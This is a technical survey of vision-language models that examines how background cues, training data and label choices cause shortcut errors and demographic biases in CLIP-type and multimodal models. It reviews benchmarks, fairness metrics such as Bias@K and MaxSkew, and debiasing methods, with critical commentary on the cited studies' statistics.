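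Shrinking every real image to 112 by 112 pixels and then enlarging it again lowered accuracy from about 85% to about 70%. This step also destroys fine detail, and 70% is still twice the accuracy of guessing. In another experiment, networks trained only on the difference between an image and its resized copy reached 88 to 89%. These differences also preserve the outlines of objects, so the networks may still have received some of the content, although Saleknia and Sabokrou treat the differences as pure traces of resizing.

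Their alternative leaves out the dataset labels. They turn each image into a vector with DINOv2, group similar vectors into three clusters, and then match clusters to collections in the way that gives the highest accuracy. This placed 46.95% of images in the correct collection, which they call near chance, though guessing gives 33.3%. The clustering does seem unaffected by resolution. When the two sets contained the same pictures before and after enlargement by software, clustering scored 50.0%, exactly chance, while a classifier trained on the same vectors scored 76.6%.

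But clustering also ignores real differences in content unless they are among the largest in the data. For example, two collections might each be half animals and half buildings, with all the animals being dogs in one and cats in the other. Two clusters would probably separate animals from buildings, so they would match the collections only at chance. The difference in content between the three web collections therefore probably lies somewhere between the two results. The correctly matched images do differ in content, with many people, interiors and clothes in CC, product pictures and logos in DataComp, and landscapes, streets and vehicles in YFCC.

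A network in training will learn a landscape or a trace of resizing as a shortcut if it correlates with the label. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) mention the danger of a pneumonia detector relying on metal tokens in the X-rays instead of signs of disease.

### How a caption ties a background to a name

In *SAGE*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) trace the problem in CLIP-type models to captions that name the object but omit the background. Most photographs of land birds show land in the background, but the caption may be only "a photo of a landbird".

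In contrastive training, each caption has to pick out its own image from the batch. Leaving aside the rescaling of vectors to length 1, a training step moves the vector of caption *i* in this direction:

$$\Delta t_i \;\propto\; v_i-\sum_{j=1}^{N} q_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here $v_i$ is the vector of the matching image, and $q_{ij}$ is the probability that the model currently assigns to image *j* being the match for caption *i*. The sum is therefore a weighted average of the image vectors in the batch.

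The matching image's vector reflects both the forest and the bird that the encoder extracts from the photograph. If few other images in the batch show a forest, subtracting their average vector removes little of the forest's contribution, and the caption's vector moves towards forests as well as towards beaks and feathers. Over many batches, details that vary from picture to picture cancel out, but the forest recurs and its effect accumulates. The image encoder adapts in the same way, so forests come to produce vectors close to that of "landbird". Forest photographs without birds would counteract this, because they would add forests to the average that is subtracted. Captions that mention the forest would also help, since the model could then link the forest to its own word.

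An example with invented numbers shows how a forest background can cause a water bird to be misclassified. If the image vector is roughly the sum of a bird part and a background part, their similarities to each label add up. The bird contributes 0.18 to "waterbird" and 0.12 to "landbird", and the forest contributes 0.05 and 0.13. The totals are 0.23 and 0.25, so the model classifies the image as "landbird". When the similarities are multiplied by 100, as is usual in CLIP, the probability of "landbird" is 88%.

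Ye and colleagues also offer a proof that such a bias leads to the wrong label. But in one step they assume that the probability of the right label is close to zero, which is most of what they need to prove.

### Worst-group accuracy

To measure the damage, testers divide the images into groups by label and cue. Two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups, and adding a second cue with two values makes eight. Worst-group accuracy (WGA) is the accuracy in the group where the model does worst:

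$$\mathrm{WGA}=\min_{g}\;\frac{\text{correct answers in group } g}{\text{images in group } g}$$

The smaller the weak group, the less it affects the average. If a model gets 95% right on the images with the usual background, but only half right on the 5% with an unusual one, its average accuracy is

$$0.95\times 95\%+0.05\times 50\%=92.75\%$$

The worst-group accuracy is 50%, yet even a perfect score on the unusual images would raise the average by only 2.5 points.

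The Waterbirds test consists of images of land birds and water birds pasted onto both land and water backgrounds. Ye and colleagues report that the CLIP model ViT-L/14 averages 88.6% accuracy on it but scores only 27.6% in its worst group, the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy. The smaller ViT-B/32 averages 80.4%, with 27.5% in its worst group. The larger model is therefore about 8 points more accurate on average but almost no better where the background is misleading.

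Worst-group accuracy is reliable only if every group has enough images. If the unusual group makes up 5% of a 1,000-image test set, it has only 50 images, and a measured accuracy of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about ±14 points.

### Changing the background

CounterAnimal is a set of photographs of 45 kinds of animal, split into an easy part and a hard part to show how much CLIP depends on familiar backgrounds. According to *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025), the split is based on CLIP's own accuracy, so CLIP is bound to do worse on the hard part, whatever the reason. The photographs in the two parts also differ in ways other than background, such as the poses of the flamingos.

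Agarwal and colleagues looked for the cause of each error made by CLIP's ViT-B/16. Their method groups similar patches of an image, stops the network from using each group in turn, and records how far the similarity to the predicted label falls. If the patches that matter most lie mainly in the background, they attribute the error to the background. The model misclassified 32.1% of the easy images and 46.6% of the hard ones. The background accounted for only 6.2% and 7.3% of these errors, or 2.0% of all easy images and 3.4% of all hard ones. By this measure, it explains about a tenth of the 14.5-point difference in error rate between easy and hard images. Most errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

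The count may be too low because the background can decide between two similar animals even when the model relies mainly on the animal, and such an error would count as object-driven.

Agarwal and colleagues built COVAR to vary one factor at a time. They took 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 33 categories and used an image-editing model to place every object in 20 settings, such as a beach, a railway track or a kitchen. They then made 11 more versions of each of the resulting 33,000 images by changing the object's size, viewpoint, position or orientation, which brought the total to 396,000.

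Replacing only the backgrounds lowered ViT-B/16's accuracy by 23.8 points on average, with drops ranging from almost nothing in some categories to more than 50 points in others. The model used to edit the images may have damaged some objects, which could explain part of the drop.

When the object was smaller, the same model's accuracy fell from 52.2% to 25.0%, and the share of errors caused by the background rose from 15.6% to 33.9%. The background therefore caused errors on about 25% of all images, up from about 7%. A change of viewpoint lowered accuracy almost as much, to 26.1%, but the background caused only 16.8% of those errors. Anyone who wants to find distant animals or small defects should therefore test the model on objects of that size.

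A newer model can make fewer errors overall and still depend more on the background. On COVAR's changed backgrounds, a large version of SigLIP 2 got 36.7% of images wrong, compared with 43.5% for OpenAI's older ViT-L/14. But background-driven errors occurred on 9.3% of all images for SigLIP 2 and 7.4% for the older model.

### Missed objects and imagined ones

A multimodal language model that relies on an object's usual surroundings may miss the object in an unusual place, or report it when only the surroundings are present. In *SpurLens*, for example, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) found that Llama-3.2 recognised fire hydrants 96% of the time in street scenes but 83% of the time in unusual places, such as a warehouse. When there was no hydrant, the model reported one seven times as often in street scenes as in random pictures.

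SpurLens searches for such cues automatically. GPT-4 proposes up to 32 things that often appear with an object, and an object detector ranks photographs by how clearly each of these things is visible. Hosseini and colleagues then ask the model, in three wordings, whether the object is present in the 50 or 100 photographs at each end of the ranking. They repeat this with photographs that don't contain the object. For each object they report the cue that makes the largest difference. These are the averages on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, in percentages of "yes" answers:

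| Model | Object present, with cue | Object present, without cue | Object absent, with cue | Object absent, without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 95.3 | 80.1 | 13.5 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.9 | 86.4 | 6.8 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 95.0 | 80.0 | 18.1 | 3.8 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 95.6 | 79.6 | 21.8 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0 | 67.6 | 11.2 | 1.4 |

Choosing the largest of many differences inflates the result. If 20 proposed cues had no effect, sampling error could still produce a largest recognition gap of up to 7 points for a model as accurate as Qwen3.5-9B, whose reported gap is 10.5. Hosseini and colleagues compared their gaps with a random baseline and found evidence of a real effect, but the table shows the worst cue for each object, and a typical cue has a smaller effect. They also warn against using the gaps to compare models, because each model has its own worst cues.

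The photographs with and without a cue can also differ in how they show the object. A hydrant in a warehouse may be smaller or partly hidden. In a more direct experiment, Hosseini and colleagues deleted the patches that showed the object before the vision encoder processed them. Qwen2-VL-7B still reported the object in 35.3% of the COCO images with a cue and 15.1% of those without one. It also did so for 5.5% of entirely black images, where only the question could have suggested the object.

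Part of the bias already exists in the vision encoder. Simple classifiers trained on an encoder's vectors, without a language model, had an average recognition gap of about 6 points.

### SpuriVerse

SpurLens starts from objects and tests models with a simple yes-no question about each. Yang and colleagues instead built the SpuriVerse benchmark from errors on a wider range of questions. GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing benchmarks and got 11,225 wrong. It then picked out 1,717 of these errors that a misleading cue might explain, and human reviewers accepted 194. In one case, a person holds an umbrella in bright sunshine and the model answers that the weather is rainy.

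For each of the 194 questions, Yang and colleagues generated ten images with the cue and ten without it. They kept a question if the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more, which left 124.

All 15 models tested did worse than guessing on the 124 original images. They scored between 15.3% and 37.9%, while guessing would score 40.7%. On ordinary questions from the same benchmarks, the models scored 64 to 85%. GPT-4o's 15.3% means little because every question was selected from its errors. The generated images with the cue are a fairer test for a model that wasn't used to select the questions. OpenAI's o3 scored 50.0% on them and 85.5% on ordinary questions.

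Yang and colleagues use the term "spurious correlation" broadly. One of their six categories covers objects that look alike, such as a mannequin mistaken for a real person, which could be a plain recognition error. The two largest categories are closer to the example of the bird and the forest. In 37% of the questions, the most prominent thing in the picture misleads the model. In 33%, the misleading cue is an object that usually appears with the wrong answer, such as ski poles carried by someone who is walking.

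### Size, data and ordinary accuracy in 194 models

In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested whether larger models, or models with higher ImageNet scores, depend less on such cues. They measured the worst-group accuracy of 194 public CLIP-type models from 16 families, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, on two tests. In CelebA, the model must decide whether a celebrity's hair is blonde, and gender is the misleading cue. In UrbanCars, the model must identify the type of car, and the misleading cues are the background and a second object. For example, a city car may appear on a country road beside a cow.

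The rank correlations between the models' properties and their scores were as follows:

| Property of the model | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training set | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Patches per image | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| ImageNet accuracy | – | 0.68 | 0.27 |

On UrbanCars, a model's parameter count is almost uncorrelated with its worst-group accuracy. A larger set of prompts raises the correlation only to 0.19. ImageNet accuracy is not a much better predictor. Three models that scored between 83% and 85% on ImageNet had worst-group accuracies of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4%.

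CelebA contains real faces and UrbanCars contains pasted cars, so they differ in more than the number of cues, and a comparison within UrbanCars is more informative. There, the correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when the background and the second object both agreed with the car, 0.49 when only the background disagreed, 0.25 when only the second object did, and 0.16 when both did. Sarridis and colleagues infer that larger models make better use of context. This helps when the context fits the object, but when both cues point to the wrong answer, it nearly cancels out the benefit of larger models' better recognition of the car itself.

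The larger model did better on ImageNet in 25 of 26 comparisons between models that differed only in size. On UrbanCars it scored 4.2 points lower on average, but it did better in 12 comparisons and worse in 13, so the average is poor evidence that larger models do worse. Individual results vary widely, and one SigLIP 2 series falls from 82.4% to 34.4% and then rises to 50.4% as the models grow.

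Sampling error alone can't explain such jumps. The published scores move in steps of 0.4 points, which suggests about 250 images per group and an interval of roughly ±6 points. But with only two possible answers, a slight overall bias toward "city car" or "country car" can sharply lower a whole group's accuracy, even if the model relies no more on the background. Worst-group accuracy doesn't distinguish this bias from greater reliance on the background.

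Scores were more consistently related to training data than to model size. Models trained on the filtered dataset DFNDR-2B averaged 78.7% in the worst group of UrbanCars, while models trained on a similar amount of unfiltered web data averaged 54.1%. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the difference to filtering alone. However, the DFNDR-2B models seem to come mostly from one family, MobileCLIP2, so the network's design may also contribute. In the researchers' own averages, models trained on filtered and unfiltered collections of a billion image-text pairs from the same source both scored 62.0% on UrbanCars, although filtering raised ImageNet accuracy from 54.0% to 77.3%.

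Smaller patches probably also help. Increasing the patch width from 16 to 32 pixels, with the rest of the model unchanged, lowered worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars in six of seven comparisons, by 6.8 points on average. Agarwal and colleagues found the same tendency with small objects in COVAR.

### Remedies and their price

Developers who know the cue can train against it. Group DRO, a method that Yang and colleagues describe, minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss:

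$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g}\;\frac{1}{|D_g|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_g}\ell_{\theta}(x,y)$$

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, $D_g$ is the set of training images in group *g*, and ℓ is the loss on one image *x* with label *y*. Someone has to name the cue in advance and record it for every training image. A simpler form of reweighting gives all groups equal total weight. If two groups hold 95% and 5% of the images, each image in the small group, including any that is mislabelled, counts 19 times as much as one in the large group.

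Just Train Twice avoids the group labels by training one model, then training a second with more weight on the images the first misclassified, but mislabeled images also tend to get extra weight. Both methods need training data for the particular task, which users of zero-shot classification usually don't have.

Changing the prompt takes much less work but has mixed results. Hosseini and colleagues prompted LLaVA-v1.6 to concentrate on key details and ignore misleading backgrounds. Its recognition of objects without their usual cue rose from 85.2% to 91.2%, but its rate of false reports when the cue was present without the object also rose, from 12.5% to 24.6%. Naming the strongest cue in the prompt reduced Qwen2-VL's false reports from 9.5% to 4.8%, but lowered its recognition of objects without the cue by 3 percentage points. To use this method, a user would first have to identify the strongest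 cue.

Yang and colleagues had more success when they prompted the model to list possible misleading features before answering. This raised GPT-4o's score on the original SpuriVerse images from 16.1% to 41.9%, which is about what guessing would achieve, and lowered its score on ordinary questions by 2 points.

For CLIP-type models, the SAGE method of Ye and colleagues can be used without knowing the cue. For each image, it tries many label templates and keeps those with the largest gap in similarity between the best-matching and worst-matching labels. Ye and colleagues report consistent gains on four benchmarks. However, a large gap only means that the template separates the labels strongly. If the model associates "landbird" with forests, a template that strengthens this association would also produce a large gap for a water bird in a forest.

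Researchers can train models on counterfactual data, such as images that pair an object with a misleading cue. Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-11B on generated SpuriVerse images and tested it on kinds of cue absent from that training. Its accuracy on the original images rose from 41.6% to 80.0%, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 73.4% to 56.8%. When they mixed ordinary questions into the training, accuracy was 71.2% on the original images and 64.7% on ordinary questions.

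Yang and colleagues take the loss as a sign that models need shortcuts for their usual performance, but it may instead come from the training set. The obvious answer is wrong in every SpuriVerse question, so a model can do well by learning to avoid it. This strategy is itself a shortcut and fails on ordinary questions.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often cues mislead. With the mixed training, the model gains 29.6 points on misleading questions and loses 8.7 on ordinary ones. If *q* is the share of misleading questions, average accuracy improves only when

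$$29.6\,q>8.7\,(1-q),\quad\text{that is, } q>23\%$$

Yang and colleagues confirmed 124 such questions among 55,911, or 0.2%. Their selection was strict, so the true share is surely higher, but it would have to be about a hundred times higher to reach 23%. The training could still be worthwhile where an error on an unusual image does far more harm than one on an ordinary image. To find out, a buyer would need to sort test images of those unusual cases into groups and compare the accuracy in each group before and after the training.

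## Unequal performance across people and places

Testers can group images of people or their belongings by gender, age, skin tone, country or income, then look for three separate problems. A model may make more errors on one group than on another. It may associate a group with stereotypes, about crime or housework for example. The training data or search results may also contain too few pictures of a group.

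A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose it labels the occupation of the person in 1,000 photographs of men and 1,000 of women, and gets 100 wrong in each group. The error rates are equal, at 10%, but if 60 of the wrong labels for women are "nurse", compared with 5 of those for men, the model wrongly labels women as nurses 12 times as often as men. Counting the men and women in the training data would not reveal this problem either if the numbers were equal. Conversely, a model that mislabels 5% of men and 15% of women, with its errors spread evenly over all occupations, has unequal error rates but no stereotype.

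### From Gender Shades to the CLIP audit

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru drew attention to unequal error rates with *Gender Shades* (2018), a test of commercial programs that classify faces by gender. They compared the programs' errors across combinations of gender and skin type, and found the most errors on darker-skinned women.

CLIP-type models brought a further difficulty, because users write the labels themselves. In *Evaluating CLIP* (2021), an OpenAI audit, Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues had CLIP classify 10,000 face photographs. The 21 labels were 14 combinations of race and gender, three crime-related labels ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person") and four non-human ones, such as "animal" and "gorilla". The table shows the percentage of faces in each group that received the harmful labels.

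| Group | Crime-related labels | Non-human labels |
|---|---|---|
| White | 24.9 | 5.5 |
| Indian | 24.4 | 7.6 |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7 | 2.0 |
| Black | 16.4 | 14.4 |
| Latino | 10.8 | 3.7 |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| East Asian | 1.3 | 0.0 |

CLIP assigned non-human labels to Black people far more often than to anyone else, but it assigned crime labels most often to White people. Part of the reason may be that CLIP picks "criminal" only if that label matches the picture better than the correct label for race and gender does. If web captions seldom mention that someone is white, the correct label may be a weak match for White faces, which would make CLIP more likely to pick another label.

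The list of available labels can greatly affect how often a model assigns harmful ones. When Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI added the label "child", the share of 10- to 19-year-olds who received a crime-related or non-human label fell from 29.5% to 14.7%. For people in their thirties, it fell only from 13.9% to 13.4%. The network was the same both times, so the rate of harmful labels depends on both the model and the label list.

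The probability threshold for reporting a label also affects the results. In a test of CLIP on photographs of members of the US Congress, the most probable labels for both genders included "lawmaker" and "legislator" at a threshold of 4%. At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" appeared for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

Stereotyped associations also occur in newer multimodal language models. *Melange* (2026) presents 12,640 scenarios, covering seven demographic categories, as text alone and as images alone. When the models gave a biased answer, it matched the human stereotype about three quarters of the time. This figure doesn't measure how often the models gave biased answers. At that rate, a model would repeat the stereotype in 3% of all questions if 4% of its answers were biased, and in 30% if 40% were.

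### Men and women in search results

Image search is a common use of CLIP-type models. The system ranks pictures by the similarity between their vectors and the vector of the query. Wang, Liu and Wang (2021), in *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?*, measured what happens when the query doesn't mention gender, as in "a person is cooking". For each query *c*, they counted the pictures among the top *K* results that show only men or only women, and then averaged over all queries *C*:

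$$\Delta_K(c)=\frac{N_{\text{men}}-N_{\text{women}}}{N_{\text{men}}+N_{\text{women}}},\qquad \mathrm{Bias@}K=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\Delta_K(c)$$

If no result shows only men or only women, Δ is zero. If six of ten results show only men and four show only women, Δ is (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2. CLIP's Bias@10 was 0.26 on a test set of 1,000 everyday photographs, which corresponds to about 63% men among the pictures showing only men or only women.

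Bias@K is signed, so opposite stereotypes can cancel when scores are averaged. A search engine that returned only men for "doctor" and only women for "nurse" would have an average Bias@K of zero across those two queries.

MaxSkew avoids this by finding the most over-represented group for each query before averaging. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, developed it at LinkedIn for lists of job candidates. If $p_a$ is the share of group *a* among the top *K* results and $q_a$ is the share it ought to have, then

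$$\mathrm{Skew}_a@K=\ln\frac{p_a}{q_a},\qquad \mathrm{MaxSkew@}K=\max_a\,\mathrm{Skew}_a@K$$

With seven men in ten results and a reference share of 50%, the skew for men is ln(0.7/0.5) = 0.34. For women it is ln(0.3/0.5) = −0.51, so MaxSkew is 0.34. Other reference shares give different values for the same results:

| Reference share of men | MaxSkew, 6 men in 10 | MaxSkew, 7 men in 10 |
|---|---|---|
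| 50% | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| 70% | 0.29 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.41 | 0.56 |

The reference share therefore determines whether reproducing an existing imbalance counts as bias. *VisoGender* (2023), a test set of people at work, uses equal shares, so a search engine has to correct for any imbalance in its collection to get a bias score of zero. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) uses each group's share of the dataset, so returning 70% men from a collection that is 70% men counts as fair. Geyik and colleagues let the user choose the share, which could be the share among qualified candidates or one required by law. Bias@K uses equal shares, so part of CLIP's score of 0.26 may come from a surplus of men in the test collection.

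Chance also raises bias scores. An unbiased search engine that drew ten pictures at random from a large, gender-balanced collection would return at least seven of one gender about 34% of the time, and its average MaxSkew@10 would be about 0.21. With the top 1,000 results, which some researchers use, the average would be only about 0.025.

With more than two groups, MaxSkew can be low even when one group is completely absent. If seven groups should each have a seventh of the results, but one is missing and the other six appear equally often, MaxSkew is ln(7/6), or only about 0.15. Geyik and colleagues therefore also report the minimum skew, which measures the worst under-representation.

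### Who appears in LAION-400M

To find out whether such associations come from the training data, researchers need to know who appears in it. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled the people in this dataset, which was used to train several CLIP-type models. About 90% of the image links still worked when they collected the pictures.

A detection program drew 277 million boxes around people. Girrbach and colleagues discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels became unreliable at that size, and kept 200 million boxes in 108 million images. A human annotator checked 200 images and found that 82.5% had correct boxes. The others had a box around something that wasn't a person or lacked a box around someone.

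For gender, three multimodal language models labelled a sample of 3 million boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. The researchers selected 100,000 of these boxes, nearly all with the same label from all three models. They trained a SigLIP classifier on most of the selected boxes and applied it to the whole collection. They used a similar procedure for seven categories of race or ethnicity, starting from pictures whose captions contained related words, such as country names.

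The classifier labelled about 42% of the boxes as men and 35% as women. About 28% of the boxes received the label White, roughly four times as many as the next largest group, Black. More than half of the boxes showed no clear race or ethnicity, so White made up over half of the race or ethnicity labels given.

Girrbach and colleagues then selected the images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words. For each group *g*, they compared its share of these images with its share of the collection as a whole:

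$$\Delta_g=\frac{\text{share of } g \text{ among images with crime words}}{\text{share of } g \text{ in the collection}}-1$$

Men's share of the images with crime words was 57% higher than their share of the whole collection. The share was 51% higher for Black people and 206% higher for Middle Eastern people, but 22% lower for both White and East Asian people. With a 206% increase, a group with 2% of all images has about 6% of those with crime words. Captions also differed in tone. Excluding neutral captions, 33% of captions for men were negative, compared with 21% for women. Middle Eastern people had the highest share of negative captions, at 40%.

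Images with crime words in their captions may show victims, judges or actors in crime films as well as criminals, and the count includes them all. Girrbach and colleagues say their results confirm the earlier audit of CLIP, but the two only partly agree. Both found that men had more links to crime than women. However, White people received the most crime labels in the CLIP audit, while their share fell among LAION's images with crime words.

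### What automatic labels can't settle

The gender classifier was right on 97.2% of its test images, but these came from the same selection of boxes as the training set, and the three models had agreed on most of those boxes. Images on which the models disagreed are probably harder. The classifier's accuracy on two outside datasets was 95% and 90%.

Race and ethnicity are harder to judge from appearance. Two people labelled 648 of the images by eye, and Girrbach and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The classifier agreed with the labellers about as well as they agreed with each other, with kappas of 0.64 and 0.65 respectively. But even if the classifier matched human judgement perfectly, its labels would reflect only how the people pictured look to others, not how they identify themselves. The gender labels also have no category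 for non-binary people.

Errors matter most when they depend on the picture's content. Girrbach and colleagues found that the classifier sometimes inferred gender from clothing when most of the person was hidden. If it also tended to label a soldier in a desert as Middle Eastern because of the setting, it would exaggerate the link between Middle Eastern people and violence. SigLIP learned from web images and captions, so it may have the associations that the audit is meant to measure. To rule this out, people would need to check a sample of the images with crime words.

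### How much of the bias comes from the data

Girrbach and colleagues also tested whether the associations in LAION-400M predict those in CLIP models trained on it. They took more than 2,000 words for social roles, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they calculated the share of women among the images that had the word in the caption and showed only women or only men. They then measured the model's association by comparing the vector of the word *c* with vectors of pictures of women (*F*) and men (*M*):

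$$d(c)=\frac{\bar{s}_F(c)-\bar{s}_M(c)}{\sigma(c)}$$

Here $\bar{s}_F$ and $\bar{s}_M$ are the word's average cosine similarities to the pictures of women and of men, and σ is the standard deviation of its similarities to all the pictures. A positive *d* means the word is closer to the pictures of women. A straight line fitted to the two measures explained between 57% and 71% of the variation in *d* from word to word, depending on which pictures of men and women were used. The result was similar for 12 CLIP models. The results for race and ethnicity were inconclusive because too few pictures of people who were not White had captions containing the chosen words.

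Co-occurrence predicts 60 to 70% of the differences in gender bias between words, not 60 to 70% of the bias itself, as the usual summary can suggest. If a model placed every word slightly closer to men than the data warranted, the percentage would stay the same. Girrbach and colleagues attribute the remaining variation to indirect effects of the data and to amplification by the models, but errors in the automatic labels could also explain some of it. Researchers would have to retrain a model on rebalanced data to show how much of the bias the data causes.

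### FHIBE

Sony AI published the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) in *Nature* in November 2025. It consists of photographs of people who agreed to take part and described themselves. The *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) lists 10,318 images of 1,981 people. According to Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* (2025), the participants come from more than 80 countries and areas and can withdraw their images at any time.

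Four contractors recruited adults, who supplied their own photographs and earned at least the local minimum wage. Participants reported their age, ancestry, pronouns and skin tone. Alice Xiang, who led the project, explains in AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025) that the team asked for pronouns because people make them public more often than their gender identity or sex. The terms of use forbid training models on the images, except for methods that detect or reduce bias.

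In *FHIBE*, a post about the research, the project's leader reports that models tended to do better on younger people and people with lighter skin, though this varied by model and task. CLIP misgendered people because of their hairstyle. BLIP-2 disproportionately placed people of African ancestry in rural settings and linked them with crime in some of its answers. The post gives no figures for these differences. Both models are several years old, so the findings may not hold for SigLIP 2 or a current chat assistant.

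FHIBE is small for detailed comparisons. The target was an even spread over 50 combinations of age, pronouns and ancestry, which would give about 40 people in each. If a model had a true success rate of 90% in every group and made one attempt per person, its worst-group accuracy would typically be about 78% by chance alone. Larger groups, such as everyone over a certain age, give more reliable results.

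FHIBE's recruitment rules probably also excluded many of the world's poorest people, because participants had to pass an English test and have photographs from a digital device released in 2011 or later. Sony excluded children to protect their privacy and rights. FHIBE therefore can't be used to test whether models still attach harmful labels to children, although people under 20 received such labels most often in the CLIP audit.

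### Objects from poorer homes and other regions

Models can also perform unequally on household objects. A stove or toothbrush in a poor home may look quite unlike those in most web photographs. Dollar Street, a collection of pictures of household objects, records the income of each home. In 2019, researchers at Facebook reported that commercial classifiers made more errors on objects from its poorer homes. GeoDE, a later collection, contains pictures of the same kinds of object from several world regions. Income data let testers compare rich and poor homes within one country, which regional data alone do not.

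Scarcity in the training data is a likely cause of unequal performance. Girrbach and colleagues conclude that LAION-400M over-represents Western culture, and Udandarao and colleagues found that CLIP does worse on concepts that are rare in its training data. CLIP would therefore tend to be less accurate at recognizing a type of stove that is common in rural kitchens but rare online.

Several causes can combine to make models less accurate on photographs taken by blind people and people with low vision. *Explaining CLIP's Performance Disparities on Data from Blind/Low Vision Users* (2024) reports that 25 versions of CLIP were on average 15 percentage points less accurate on these photographs than on web images. Accuracy was 25 points lower for objects related to disability than for other objects. Poor lighting and partly hidden objects also caused errors. The models did 7 points worse when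 a description named an object's material instead of its colour.

Similar causes could affect accuracy on pictures from poorer homes, which may show unfamiliar objects in dim rooms. Training on more pictures of local stoves would help with the unfamiliar objects but not with the lighting. A developer who finds an accuracy gap between income groups therefore needs to compare similar objects under similar lighting before deciding what to fix.

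### The dispute over more data

Researchers disagree about whether larger training sets reduce social bias. Berg, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*, found less gender bias in models with larger training sets. They searched a set of face images with phrases such as "a photo of a smart person" and used MaxSkew to measure gender bias in the top 1,000 results. MaxSkew was between 0.185 and 0.233 for four CLIP models trained on 400 million image-text pairs, between 0.206 and 0.259 for four models trained on 15 million, and 0.292 for one trained on 5.6 million. The first two ranges overlap, and the training sets came from different sources, so size may not be the reason for the difference.

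Girrbach and colleagues cite two studies with the opposite result, in which bias increased when the training data grew from LAION-400M to a collection of 2 billion pairs. In one, models trained on the larger collection more often labelled Black and Latino men as criminals. Model size may matter too. A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that CLIP models with larger image encoders were more confident when they gave people harmful labels.

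The two sides measured different kinds of bias, so both results could be correct. More data of the same composition gives a model more examples of rare objects and people, which should reduce some unequal error rates. But the proportions stay the same, so there is little reason to expect the model's association between men and crime to weaken. Even for error rates the benefit is limited, since none of the larger models or training sets closed the gap for photographs by blind users. A fair way to test the effect of training set size would be to train the same network on random samples of different sizes from one collection, as Fang and colleagues did for robustness to new images.

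### What debiasing changes

Some methods try to remove bias from a model after training. Wang and colleagues calculated how much each of the roughly 500 numbers in CLIP's vectors reveals about the gender of the person pictured, then deleted the 100 most revealing ones from both image and text vectors. On the 1,000 everyday photographs, Bias@10 fell from 0.265 to 0.206, which corresponds to a drop in the share of men from about 63% to 60%. The correct picture came first for 46.1% of queries, down from 48.2%. The method can't go much further, because deleting 400 numbers reduced that share to 11.3%.

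In a separate test with pictures of 100 occupations, the deletion reduced the average difference in similarity between men and women by 42%, but the difference grew for "doctor" and "police officer", though it stayed small. The average can therefore improve while the difference grows for the occupation a particular user cares about.

To reduce bias in CLIP, Berg and colleagues left its encoders unchanged and added two trainable vectors to the start of each text query. A second network, the adversary, predicted a person's gender from the similarities between their picture and a set of neutral phrases, while training adjusted the added vectors to make those predictions fail. This alone reduced the bias measures by 69 to 80%, but lowered performance on ordinary tasks by up to 25%. When the training also rewarded correct matches between images and captions, the bias measures fell by 52 to 65%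 and performance on ordinary tasks changed by −1% to +3%.

Measured reductions in bias are uncertain. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) shows that gender tests also pick up objects and other details that tend to appear with men or women. Masking 10% of the objects in the test images changed the measured bias by an average of 16.6% for a CLIP model and 20.1% for LLaVA-OneVision. Wang and colleagues' method reduced Bias@10 by 18 to 24%, depending on the test set. The measures differ, but a reduction of this size could depend heavily on which objects appear in the images.

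Both methods need pictures labelled with the attribute being debiased, and these results are for gender. Berg and colleagues note that users can adapt their method to other attributes, but each one needs its own labels. After debiasing for gender alone, a search could return five men and five women who are all young and White. Removing information about gender may also harm searches that specify it, such as "a women's football team". Wang and colleagues tested only gender-neutral queries, so their recall figures don't measure this harm. Before adopting either method, a developer would need to repeat the tests for every group that matters in the application and include queries that mention gender.

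## Objects recognised, relations missed

A search for "a dog chasing a cat" should not return pictures of a cat chasing a dog, although the two captions contain the same words. Telling the captions apart requires compositional understanding, the ability to work out meaning from the parts and how they fit together. This includes binding, which *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) defines as linking attributes to the right objects. A model that lacked binding would match "a black dog and a white cat" to a photograph of a white dog and a black cat. CLIP-type models usually recognise the dog and the cat but often fail to tell which animal is chasing the other.

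### Why word order hardly affects the loss

In contrastive training, CLIP has to pick the right caption for an image from a batch of 32,768. If the image shows a dog chasing a cat, nearly all the other captions are about different things, so the words "dog" and "cat" are enough to identify the right one. Word order matters only if the batch also contains the caption "a cat chasing a dog".

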